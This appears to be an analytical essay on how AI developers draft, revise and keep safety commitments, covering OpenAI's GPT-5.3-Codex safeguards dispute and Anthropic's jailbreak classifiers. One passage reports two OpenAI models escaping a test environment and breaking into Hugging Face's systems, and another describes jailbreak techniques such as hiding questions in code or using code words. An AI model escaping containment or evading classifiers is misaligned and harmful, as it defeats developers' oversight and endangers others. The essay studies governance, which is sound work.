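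People who study the accident disagree about how far Vaughan's account explains it. She argues that managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives to protect the schedule, and finds that they broke no launch rule that evening. But the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his superiors in writing six months earlier that the joint could cause a loss of human life, so the danger did not seem normal to everyone. Thiokol also had a valuable contract with NASA, and the agency was under pressure to fly more often. These explanations are compatible, since commercial pressure is more effective when the official record already describes the risk as acceptable. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam insulation struck its wing. The agency had for years treated such strikes mainly as a maintenance problem.

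### How far the comparison holds for AI developers

Research on rules supports AI developers removing a requirement that nobody can meet, or supplying the means to meet it, before people get used to working around it. Hale and colleagues argue that when operators and supervisors think a rule is unworkable, they collude in breaking it, and a general habit of breaking rules develops. The same could happen at an AI company if engineers come to see its safety framework as mere paperwork.

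The lesson of *Challenger* is more about the circumstances in which a rule is revised than about whether it is loosened or tightened. A company repeats NASA's cycle if it finds its model closer to a danger threshold than expected, studies the problem, approves a looser threshold and then has no accident. Careful analysis does not protect the company if reviewers ask only whether each new position is slightly worse than the last. They would also need to ask whether anyone would have accepted the present position when the first version was written, and whether the company has removed the cause of the problem or just learned to live with it. Thiokol was already working on a better joint in 1985, but the shuttle kept flying with the old one.

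The comparison is weakest where it suggests that workers break bad rules because they have no choice. The shunter didn't write the rule book, couldn't change it, and risked his own safety between the buffers. An AI company writes its own rules and can delay a product, and most of the people it might harm are not its employees. Hale and colleagues find that people resist rules most when outsiders impose them, and that involving the people who use the rules makes compliance more likely. If so, AI companies ought to keep their own commitments more reliably than railway workers kept rules imposed on them, and they have less excuse when they don't. The analogy fits better within a company, where the engineers who run the tests may have had little part in writing the policy.

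Experience also accumulates more slowly in AI. Shunters coupled wagons every day, and the shuttle had flown 24 times before the *Challenger* disaster, enough to show the link between temperature and O-ring damage. A developer applies a given threshold to only a handful of models, each different from the last, so the absence of a catastrophe after three or four releases is hardly any evidence that the threshold is safe.

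In their cycle, Hale and Borys also assume that a rule's users, their supervisors and the experts who approve changes are different people with different interests. In a frontier AI company, the executives who want to release a model also propose changes to the policy that governs its release. NASA, by contrast, had to ask another company for its recommendation, and that company recommended against launching before reversing its position the same evening.

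## Do AI companies ignore, game or avoid commitments that fit badly?

Railway shunters stepped between moving wagons because the rule against it sometimes made their job impossible. Karnofsky thinks badly fitting commitments do comparable damage inside AI companies. Staff may bias their judgements, follow a promise's wording but not its purpose, or test less than they should, and needless alarms may damage a company's credibility. But companies also break good rules when they are in a hurry, so a company that takes a shortcut under a bad rule might have taken the same one under a good rule.

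### Pressure on the people who judge the risk

The most direct evidence of distorted judgement is Karnofsky's account of working under Anthropic's old policy. People generally thought the policy required protection against state-backed hackers for any model past its upper thresholds for weapons (CBRN-4) or AI research (AI R&D-5). In Karnofsky's view, this meant a pause or something close to it, so declaring a threshold crossed could have been extremely damaging to the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the dangerous abilities and that the safeguards were on track.

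By his account, preparation suffered too. The work towards ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but the goals for ASL-4 were "daunting and abstract". Staff could try long shots that would probably waste their effort, or they could improve security step by step and hope that regulation or slow technical progress would keep the requirement from taking effect.

Karnofsky was in a position to know, since he had advised on the policy from about a year after Anthropic adopted it, and few insiders say in public that their employer's risk assessments were under strain. But the admission also supports the rewrite of the policy that he had spent a year promoting. He describes an incentive and does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, though people under pressure are badly placed to notice whether it influenced them. His account is good evidence that the pressure existed. Showing that it changed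 a decision would take records, such as testers' first drafts or written dissents. Williams and Freund list the same incentive among the reasons for the rewrite, but they are relaying the company's argument, so they don't independently confirm his account.

Anthropic may also have lost focus on ASL-4 because it had left most of its safeguards undefined. Staff would struggle to work urgently on an undefined goal even if it was within reach.

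Karnofsky's testimony is also less about bad fit than about the consequences of a positive finding, which created the pressure he describes. A perfectly judged rule that stopped a truly dangerous model would have equally serious consequences and put the same pressure on the people running the tests. If so, loosening the rule would relieve the pressure, but so would giving the decision to people who don't bear the consequences. To separate the effect of the consequences from that of bad fit, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same test results and tell only one group what a positive finding would trigger. Differences between the groups would measure the effect of the consequences. Repeating the exercise with a threshold that outside experts considered sound would show whether bad fit adds anything.

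A comparison of Anthropic before and after its policy change is too unclear to help much. The company published its first risk report together with the new policy, when a pause no longer depended on the report's findings, and METR still judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. But staff presumably did much of the work on the report while the old policy was in force.

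OpenAI's conduct partly tests the idea that companies will not declare a threshold crossed when the consequences are burdensome. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI cited developments involving its Critical cybersecurity threshold among the reasons its safeguards work had become more urgent, and said it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It has since applied the Critical level to its newest models. So a company will sometimes accept a burdensome finding. The burden was moderate, though, because specifying a standard takes much less time than building defences against a hostile state. OpenAI had also just had a public security failure, which made denial harder.

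### Simple promises that companies missed

AI companies have a poor record even on promises that are easy to keep, which suggests that bad fit is not the main reason they fall short. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. By late 2025 eight of them had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Each company could largely choose what to put in its framework, so it is hard to see how the promise could have fitted badly.

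Companies were also late with reports on individual models. Google had pledged at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on its major new models (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025 it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" and said the model led common benchmarks by meaningful margins. Google published a six-page model card, which describes how a model was built and tested, three weeks later and a longer report in late June. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 UK lawmakers had signed a letter calling the delay a failure to honour the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

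Google had some room to argue that it had kept its Seoul promise to report publicly, which set no deadline. It had also said that the detailed report would come with the final version of the model. The lawmakers seem to have noticed the gap, since they asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model. Few readers would guess that a model can be open to the public and still not count as released. The promise was poorly drafted, but a company could easily have resolved the ambiguity in favour of publishing.

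OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. The first White House pledges covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI may therefore have kept its White House pledge as written, and readers who expected a report with every launch had assumed more than the company had promised. Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but it gave little detail.

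Commercial haste explains these cases much better than bad fit, which hardly explains them. Anthropic missed its testing deadline by only three days, though it considered the testing interval badly designed. Google took three weeks to publish a short document that nobody considered a bad idea. Two cases from two companies are weak evidence about companies in general. A proper comparison would take many promises that were about equally burdensome to keep, have outsiders sort them into sensible and ill-judged without knowing which were kept, and count how often companies broke each kind.

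### OpenAI's dispute over two columns in a table

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had solved 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI could not rule out that it could automate an attack from start to finish.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the protections for a model rated High in cybersecurity include safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developers or works against them. These safeguards are required whenever the company uses the model internally on a large scale, and the safeguards column of the framework's table adds no further condition. In the risk column, OpenAI explains that a model able to get around its technical controls could undermine the company's management of every other risk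 "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

OpenAI's safeguards did not meet the required standard. It monitored staff use only after the fact, and it admitted in the model's safety report that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal case that internal use was safe. It also wrote there that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that it saw no evidence of long-range autonomy in this model. But it also said that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies.

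Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group said this also violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI said that its internal experts had confirmed the proxy results and that it was confident it had complied with the law. The state Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

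The claim of ambiguity has some merit. In a second table, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy as an area for research and wrote that any model rated High would need a misalignment report. That entry could cover every High model, or only High models that also have long-range autonomy. The evidence about the model's autonomy was also mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test by the security company Irregular that required planning and carrying out multistage attacks.

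Still, the plainer reading of the safeguards column favours the critics, and OpenAI settled two doubts in its own favour. It chose the looser reading of its text and then judged, without a reliable test, that under that reading the requirement did not cover the model. A company that had found an honest drafting mistake could have amended the framework, explained the change and then released the model. OpenAI instead addressed the matter in a note in the model's safety report and promised to clarify the wording later.

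OpenAI said it was speeding up work on the safeguards, and did not argue that they were pointless. In July, two of its models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a locked-down test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that the models apparently worked on their own for days, and quoted Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asking "where are the safeguards now". The episode suggests that the worry behind the requirement was sound. It is weaker evidence on whether the missing safeguards would have helped, because these were different models and they escaped during a test, while the requirement concerned large-scale use by staff.

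Anthropic's security goal caused similar confusion before its ASL-3 deadline. Karnofsky writes that some people thought the company was trying to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing model weights, while others thought it was aiming lower. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic was correcting a drafting fault when it excluded such insiders in May 2025. But he also calls the stricter goal unrealistic in the time Anthropic had, so the change also removed a requirement the company probably could not have met.

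If the problem were only honest drafting faults, some companies should find, when they first apply their text, that it demands more than they had thought, and tighten their practice before a release. Here both companies settled on the less demanding reading. A list of every clarification made within about two months of a major release, showing whether each made the commitment more or less demanding, would be a fair test of whether ill-fitting text or the approaching launch was responsible.

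A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. Zhu found nine cases in which developers replaced a published framework file without giving it a new version label, and two of these changed the commitments materially. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once referred to acceleration "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", but now refers only to "historical rates", and the company described its thresholds as "sharpened". Google may have had a good reason to drop the number, since Anthropic has found a doubling of progress very hard to measure. But outsiders could have checked a claim about a doubling, whereas the new wording contains no definite figure to check.

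California's law, which took effect in 2026, does not seem to have made revisions easier to follow so far. The companies' accounts failed to clearly identify 60% of the material changes in the three earlier revisions that Zhu could compare, and 67% in the five since. These are too few revisions to say that the law had no effect.

### Shorter tests

A company can also miss that a model has crossed a threshold because it has not tested the model thoroughly enough. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to assess its newest models, and that its testing had become less thorough. Testers had six months with GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times based its report on eight people familiar with the matter, according to the summary in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*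 (2025).

Four days later, OpenAI said in its revised framework that new training methods let it release better models more often, so it needed tests that could keep pace, with occasional deeper checks. The two accounts are compatible, since automated tests are faster and a company racing its rivals will want faster tests.

OpenAI is unlikely to have cut its testing time to avoid an unwelcome finding. In the same framework, it said its tests had so far shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If OpenAI believed this, it had little reason to fear the results of longer testing. The cuts also seem to have affected testing in general, not only the tests whose results could have expensive consequences.

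Companies still have a motive to avoid test results that would trigger their commitments. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reviews experiments on how people treat inconvenient information. In some, one person decides how to split money with another and can stay unsure how the choice affects the other person. People use that uncertainty as an excuse to choose selfishly while still appearing fair. Other researchers found that people put off learning things that would impose an obligation on them. An if-then commitment attaches an obligation to a test result, so it creates the same kind of situation. But the people in these experiments were deciding for themselves, whereas a company has testers whose job is to find out, and some of them would object to avoiding the results.

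*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) applies this concern to AI with a mathematical model. The model treats a test result as a lower bound on what a system can do, and is partly meant to help researchers think through how competition and policy can leave testing underdeveloped or subject to perverse incentives. It does not measure what companies do.

The evidence on whether OpenAI avoided its commitments with GPT-5.3-Codex is mixed. OpenAI paid for 3,526 hours of attempts to defeat one of its safeguards and published the embarrassing results, including a universal jailbreak that the UK's AI Security Institute developed in about ten hours. A company that wanted to stay ignorant would not have done that. But the need for the missing safeguards depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no robust test for that. This could be avoidance, or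 it could be because long-range autonomy is hard to test, as is widely agreed.

Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how many hours each developer spent testing for each kind of risk, and what consequences a bad result would have had for the developer. If commercial haste is the cause, testing should shrink everywhere at about the same time. If companies are avoiding bad news, testing should shrink most where a bad result has the worst consequences for them, and improve again once they remove those consequences. Outsiders don't have these figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist.

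### Have false alarms cost developers their credibility?

Karnofsky's worry about crying wolf is a forecast. He expects companies to stay in the zone of ambiguity for a long time. He thinks a company that paused alone during that period would "look deluded and over-alarmist", while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

The closest thing to a false alarm so far is Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 in May 2025. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. That precaution did not make the US government dismiss Anthropic's next warning, in 2026, about the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos model. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes the Trump administration as firmly opposed to intervention until then. On 2 June, the administration issued an executive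 order to coordinate federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release.

This is evidence against any large loss of trust, but not strong evidence. Anthropic had presented ASL-3 as a precaution, and officials who paid no attention to it could not have been disappointed. The Stimson Center also points out that the order followed a public clash over the military use of Claude, so the administration may have had more than one motive.

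Some people did discount the warning about Mythos because of earlier ones. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalled a 2024 study that had raised similar fears, in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the software flaws that researchers gave it. He conceded that Mythos can also find flaws on its own, but argued that even this was not new, since Anthropic had made a similar point about Opus 4.6. The earlier warnings had made this one sound familiar to him, which is roughly how a crying-wolf effect would begin. But he was one sceptic, and the earlier warnings were not clearly false. They could equally be accurate reports of a growing ability.

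People may also distrust a warning because it comes from the company selling the product, even if every past alarm was right. A survey could separate this distrust from the effect of false alarms by asking the same officials how much they trust such warnings before and after each one, and by including warnings from government institutes, which have nothing to sell. Nobody appears to have done this. It would also be hard to decide which alarms were false. Forecasters can check whether a tornado touched down, but when a developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked.

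## Should early commitments have been written as precise rules or broad standards?

Several disputes between developers and their critics have been about wording. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about two columns of a table, and Anthropic and Habryka disagreed about the word "insiders". Better drafting might have prevented some of these disputes and some of the revisions.

Lawyers call a precise requirement a rule and a broad one a standard. A rule, such as driving no faster than 70 miles per hour, fixes in advance what someone must do. A standard, such as driving at a reasonable speed, names the goal and leaves its application to later judgement. The speed example comes from *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter on regulating frontier AI that calls standards "principles". Anthropic also uses "standard" for a set of safeguards, but this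 section uses the word in its legal sense.

### When a rule is worth writing

Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards* argues that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, because under a standard someone has to work out the answer each time. Rules are therefore cheaper overall when the same situation recurs often.

As an invented example, suppose experts need 100 days to write a rule and one day to apply it, while a standard takes 10 days to write and 10 days to apply. After *n* uses, the rule has taken 100 + *n* days and the standard 10 + 10*n*. The totals are equal at ten uses, and after that the rule takes less time. But if the technology changes so fast that the experts must rewrite the rule after every five uses, each five uses take 105 days under the rule and at most 60 under the standard, so the rule never saves time overall.

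A developer applies each capability threshold to a handful of models a year, and the tests for it go out of date quickly, so the cost argument favours standards for thresholds. It favours rules for frequent, routine matters, such as who may access a model's weights or how long to keep logs.

This calculation leaves out who does the judging. If a driver and the police disagree about a reasonable speed, a court decides. When an AI company writes a standard for itself, its executives usually decide whether the company has met it, and they may find the standard easy to apply because they apply it leniently.

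### Do rules give more certainty?

John Braithwaite argued in 2002 that precise rules give less certainty than principles when the conduct they govern is complex and changing, even though people usually defend rules by saying that they let everyone know where they stand.

Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal as a case of gaming the rules. The cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions only while the test ran. Regulators could be certain that a car had passed and still not know how much it polluted on the road. Anthropic's first autonomy threshold had a milder version of the same problem, because its pass mark was exact but its link to danger was unclear.

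Principles give certainty only if the people applying them understand them in much the same way, and frontier AI developers don't yet have that shared understanding. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety but admits that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

### Should the rules come later?

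Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers begin mostly with high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor companies' compliance, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. They think the approach should probably become more rule-based over time. They would keep any law requiring scaling policies fairly abstract for now, because the risks are poorly understood, attempts to set thresholds are new, no best practices exist for testing dangerous capabilities, and experts disagree about which safeguards suit which danger.

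Nuclear regulators in the United States began with specific requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after it had become clear that the requirements could not prevent accidents like the one at Three Mile Island. Schuett's team points out that these regulators initially knew more than industry because the American military had developed nuclear technology first, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

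Anthropic has so far followed the nuclear path. It modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take specific precautions for each class of dangerous organism, down to where they put hand-washing sinks. Laboratories already have most of those organisms. By contrast, Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its higher levels described systems nobody had ever built, and compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it". It wrote detailed requirements for ASL-3 anyway, then made them less specific in both of its large rewrites. By the criteria in *From Principles to Rules*, some of those details came too early.

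However, the chapter is a poor defence of vague company policies because it is about law. Schuett and colleagues want the law to stay abstract partly because companies have the expertise and relevant information, which is a reason for companies to supply the detail. If the law requires only that a developer have a policy, and the policy commits the developer only to reducing risk enough, nobody has written down what the developer will do.

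*From Principles to Rules* recommends starting with broad principles only under close oversight, because it assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. It says a more rules-heavy approach might be better if that assumption or any of its six others is rejected. Companies have taken up the flexibility faster than governments have supplied the oversight. California's law may encourage vagueness, since a company that must follow its published framework can lower its legal risk by publishing clauses that are hard to breach.

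### What the companies wrote

Real frameworks mix rules and standards, sometimes in the same sentence.

| Document | Clause | Type | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | Test after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Rule | Test dates, if Anthropic publishes them |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | Keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days | Rule | Nothing directly, but an auditor could check the logs |
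| Anthropic, version 1.0 | Fix a dangerous jailbreak in, for example, half the time in which a catastrophe could realistically occur | Standard that looks like a rule | Almost nothing, since nobody knows that time |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Show that weights are "highly protected" against most attackers, use equivalent interim measures, or delete them | Standard with evidence and a default | A summary of the evidence |
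| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Developers should make a "strong argument" that weapons misuse will not become significantly more likely | Standard, as a recommendation | How good the published argument is |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Publish a risk report every three to six months and show the full text to at least 200 employees | Rule | Publication dates |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing a High model | Standard | Whether OpenAI describes its safeguards |
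| OpenAI, 2025 | Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Rule that contains a standard | OpenAI's own statements |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Have security staff on call day and night for High models | Rule | Public summaries of security audits |

Anthropic's precise rules have moved from safety measures to procedure. In 2024 it made its ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". It now calls specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", but it still sets exact deadlines for reports and a minimum of 200 readers. Kaplow's reasoning partly supports this, since reports recur and deadlines are easy to apply. But although outsiders can check that a report came out on time, that doesn't show whether the model is safe. Procedural rules also need revising. Anthropic promised to show the full report to all staff with regular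 clearance, then replaced that promise with the 200-reader minimum less than five months later.

The first version had one feature that deserved to last. If a test showed that a model was near the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and then examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write new tests and put the updated policy through its approval process before resuming training. If a safeguard proved impossible to build, however, Anthropic had only the ordinary process for amending the policy.

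OpenAI backs its promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk with internal requirements and review. It must set a level of effectiveness that each safeguard has to reach, and a panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the safeguards are enough. But the published framework doesn't include those levels, and its examples of safeguards are not meant as a definitive checklist. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group, although OpenAI's board can reverse it.

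The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The same standard can therefore require less of OpenAI as rivals release more dangerous systems, though OpenAI has promised to announce any such reduction. In 2023 Anthropic ruled out such comparisons when deciding a model's level, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Drafters can prevent a standard from shifting in this way by specifying a fixed baseline for measuring risk.

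### One commitment written three ways

Suppose a developer is drafting its policy in January 2025. It expects to have a model by early 2027 that could seriously help a beginner make a known biological weapon, and it wants to stop criminals and other non-state hackers from stealing the weights. As a rule, its promise might read:

> If a model passes half of our biology tasks, we will not release it or train a stronger one until all access to its weights requires approval from two people, nobody can download the weights, and our chips keep them encrypted while the model runs.

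As a standard:

> If a model could seriously help a beginner make a biological weapon, we will protect its weights well enough that non-state hackers are unlikely to steal them.

The developer could also keep the standard and add the evidence it will need, along with a default, meaning what happens if the evidence is missing:

> We will apply this standard to every model unless our published tests rule out such help. We will keep the weights on an isolated network, and will not release the model or train a stronger one, until an outside security team has spent eight weeks trying to steal the weights, has failed, and has published its findings.

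In January 2026, a year early, a new model passes 60% of the biology tasks. The company has the first two controls, but no supplier makes an encrypted chip fast enough to run the model, and none expects to for two years.

Under the rule, anyone who sees the test score and the list of controls knows that the company may not release the model. The company can leave a finished model unused for two years while it waits for the required chip, break its promise, or amend the policy. Waiting may add no safety if an isolated network would stop the same thieves. If the company amends the policy, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the chip was impossible or just expensive. Even if the chips had existed, the company could have kept its promise exactly while a gang bribed the two employees who approve each other's access.

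The capability's early arrival doesn't itself undermine the rule, because the capability triggers the controls. If the company had promised the controls "by January 2027", it could have left the weights poorly guarded for a year without breaking that promise.

Under the standard, the company doesn't have to revise anything. The wording lets it either move the weights to an isolated network or decide that two controls are enough. Its security team had planned on another year of work, so the executives have a strong reason to settle for two. Outsiders can check little beyond whether the company says it has met the goal. Even a theft would not prove that the company broke its commitment, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

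If the commitment specifies what evidence the company needs before release and what happens by default until then, the missing chip is not a breach, because the commitment never mentioned it. The model stays on the isolated network while the outside team attacks. Suppose the team gets in during the third week through a maintenance account. The company takes six weeks to close that route, and a second eight-week attempt fails. The company releases the model after about four months, and the public can read how the team got in and what the company did about it.

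| What an outsider could check | Rule | Standard | Standard with evidence and a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the promise cover this model? | Yes, from the test score | No, the company decides | Yes, unless the published tests rule out serious help |
| Has the company kept the promise? | Yes, if an auditor confirms the controls | Hardly at all | Yes for release, by comparing dates, but not for secret training |
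| Are the weights hard to steal? | No | No | Partly, from the team's findings |

This draft has weaknesses too. The company would probably choose and pay the outside team, and a patient thief might succeed where the team failed. Eight weeks may be the wrong length and need revising. But the model stays unreleased in the meantime, so the company can't release it sooner by being slow to produce evidence.

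Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy comes closest to this draft, and it names an isolated network as a possible interim measure. Anthropic promised to delete the weights if it could not protect them adequately, and to pause training equally capable models until its security was ready. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged the evidence, and the yearly outside review covered only whether the company had followed its procedures. The policy also listed the attackers that the safeguards had to stop, and Anthropic narrowed that list days before it first applied the safeguards. A commitment that requires evidence and sets a default still needs revision, and a company can revise it at a convenient moment.

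The default also has to be one that a company can tolerate. Four months on an isolated network is an expensive delay, but a company can plan for it. If the only default were a pause of several years, whoever judges the evidence would face the pressure that Karnofsky described, which is another reason to use an outside judge.

### Can anyone break a vague standard?

Vague standards may need few revisions only because little can violate them, as is true of the bare standard in the example. OpenAI's experience supports this. When the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its framework, it relied on a clause that named a kind of safeguard and said when OpenAI needed it. The group would have had far less to work with if OpenAI had promised only to minimise risk sufficiently. The fact that a clause has gone a long time without amendment is therefore no evidence that it is well drafted.

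But a vague promise can still be broken. Negligence law requires reasonable care, which is about as vague as OpenAI's phrase, yet people often lose negligence cases because a court decides whether they took reasonable care and can order them to pay. Each judgment also gives later courts an example of what reasonable care requires, so the standard becomes more precise with use.

Outside reviewers have begun to assess AI frameworks, but their findings have few consequences. METR could find fault with Anthropic's case on automated research because Anthropic had published an argument, but the finding did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

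One clause in version 3.4 goes slightly further by requiring Anthropic to obtain a full outside review if a risk report covers a model past its automated-research threshold and omits information that a "reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is among those who can decide that a report meets these conditions, and it can also request a review of any risk report. The executives therefore don't have the only say, though the clause requires a review, not a pause.

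Drafters can check a clause before publishing it by writing down what the company would have to do to break it. In the example, the company would break the rule by releasing the model without the chips. It would break the standard that requires evidence and sets a default by releasing the model before the outside team had tried and failed to steal the weights. It would break the bare standard only by releasing a model whose weights it admitted were easy to steal, which no company would do. OpenAI would break its framework by releasing a High model with no report on its safeguards, but probably not by writing a weak report.

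Anthropic could have applied this check in 2023 without predicting how the technology would develop, because it already knew that it could not name the right safeguards for models far beyond its own. If it had stated the goal, the evidence required, and what would happen without that evidence, it would have had less reason to rewrite its lists of controls. Better drafting would have helped less with the thresholds, because a company that misunderstands the danger will aim a standard at the wrong thing as easily as a rule.

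## Did the early commitments improve testing and safeguards despite their flaws?

Even a loosely worded commitment can change what a company builds. In 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard for released models called for protection "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability, which is hardly more precise than OpenAI's promise to minimise risk sufficiently. In trying to meet it, Anthropic produced its best-documented safeguard, the classifiers that screen conversations for weapons-related material. They count as a gain from the policy only if Anthropic would not have built them anyway. The same condition applies to the other gains people attribute to the early frameworks.

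### The classifiers

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but jailbreaks get around this training. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use" when the company made its commitment. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. It expects a novice building a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that unlocks a single answer is much less dangerous.

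The classifiers add a check outside the model. As Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A version of Claude without refusal training then writes example questions and answers of each kind. Anthropic translates and rewords these examples, hides some of them inside known jailbreaks, and trains smaller models on them to tell the two kinds apart. In the original design, one classifier checked the user's message, and another scored Claude's reply as it appeared and cut it off if the score rose too high.

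Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours, but the prototype also refused many more harmless requests than later versions did. A more practical version let through 4.4% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 86% without classifiers. The result against human attackers and the figures on practicality therefore come from different systems. In a later public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got past them on all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours.

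Further testing revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code, or have Claude reply in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. A classifier that saw only the question or only the reply could miss the danger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that checks the two together. It was more robust but needed 50% more computation, so the researchers put a lighter check, called a probe, in front of it. The probe is a simple calculation on the numbers that Claude already produces internally while writing. It flags about 5.5% of traffic, and only that traffic goes on to the separate classifier.

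| | First system, January 2025 | Newest published system, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Ordinary requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Attack testing by people | Over 3,000 hours, on the stricter prototype | About 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts |
| Result of that testing | No universal jailbreak | One high-risk weakness, no universal jailbreak |

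These figures, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* uses to present the improvement, slightly overstate the new design's gains. Just before the redesign, the older type of classifier refused only 0.073% of ordinary requests, so most of the fall from 0.38% had already happened. The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in computation is relative to the computation-heavy intermediate design. Relative to the older type, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still very large.

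The evidence of greater robustness is thinner. Testers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older type of system and one in 198,000 on the new one. If the new system were no better, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 weaknesses in that many attempts, but they would still have roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming that attempts are independent. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks in the version just before the newest.

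Wrongful refusals did not stay low either. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it widened the classifiers' safety margin, so they blocked more requests that were probably harmless. In August 2026 it cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It still blocked some work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

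### Would Anthropic have built them anyway?

There is unusually direct evidence that Anthropic would not have developed its classifiers without its policy, or at least not so soon. Sharma and colleagues write in a footnote that they did the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy. They wrote this more than a year before Anthropic rewrote the policy, when nobody needed the classifiers as an argument for or against revising it. Karnofsky also writes that researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because of the policy, and that Anthropic would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like it. His account carries some weight because he was arguing at the time for dropping much of the old policy. But he also helped to invent such policies, and would naturally like them to have achieved something.

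Karnofsky's explanation is plausible because much of the difficulty was organisational. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them working as those systems changed. Other staff had to deal with complaints, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and get the companies that offer Claude on their own platforms to run the same checks. These people had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a shared goal and put a senior official in charge of it. Without that, some teams probably would not have done their part, and a few gaps are enough to let an attacker in.

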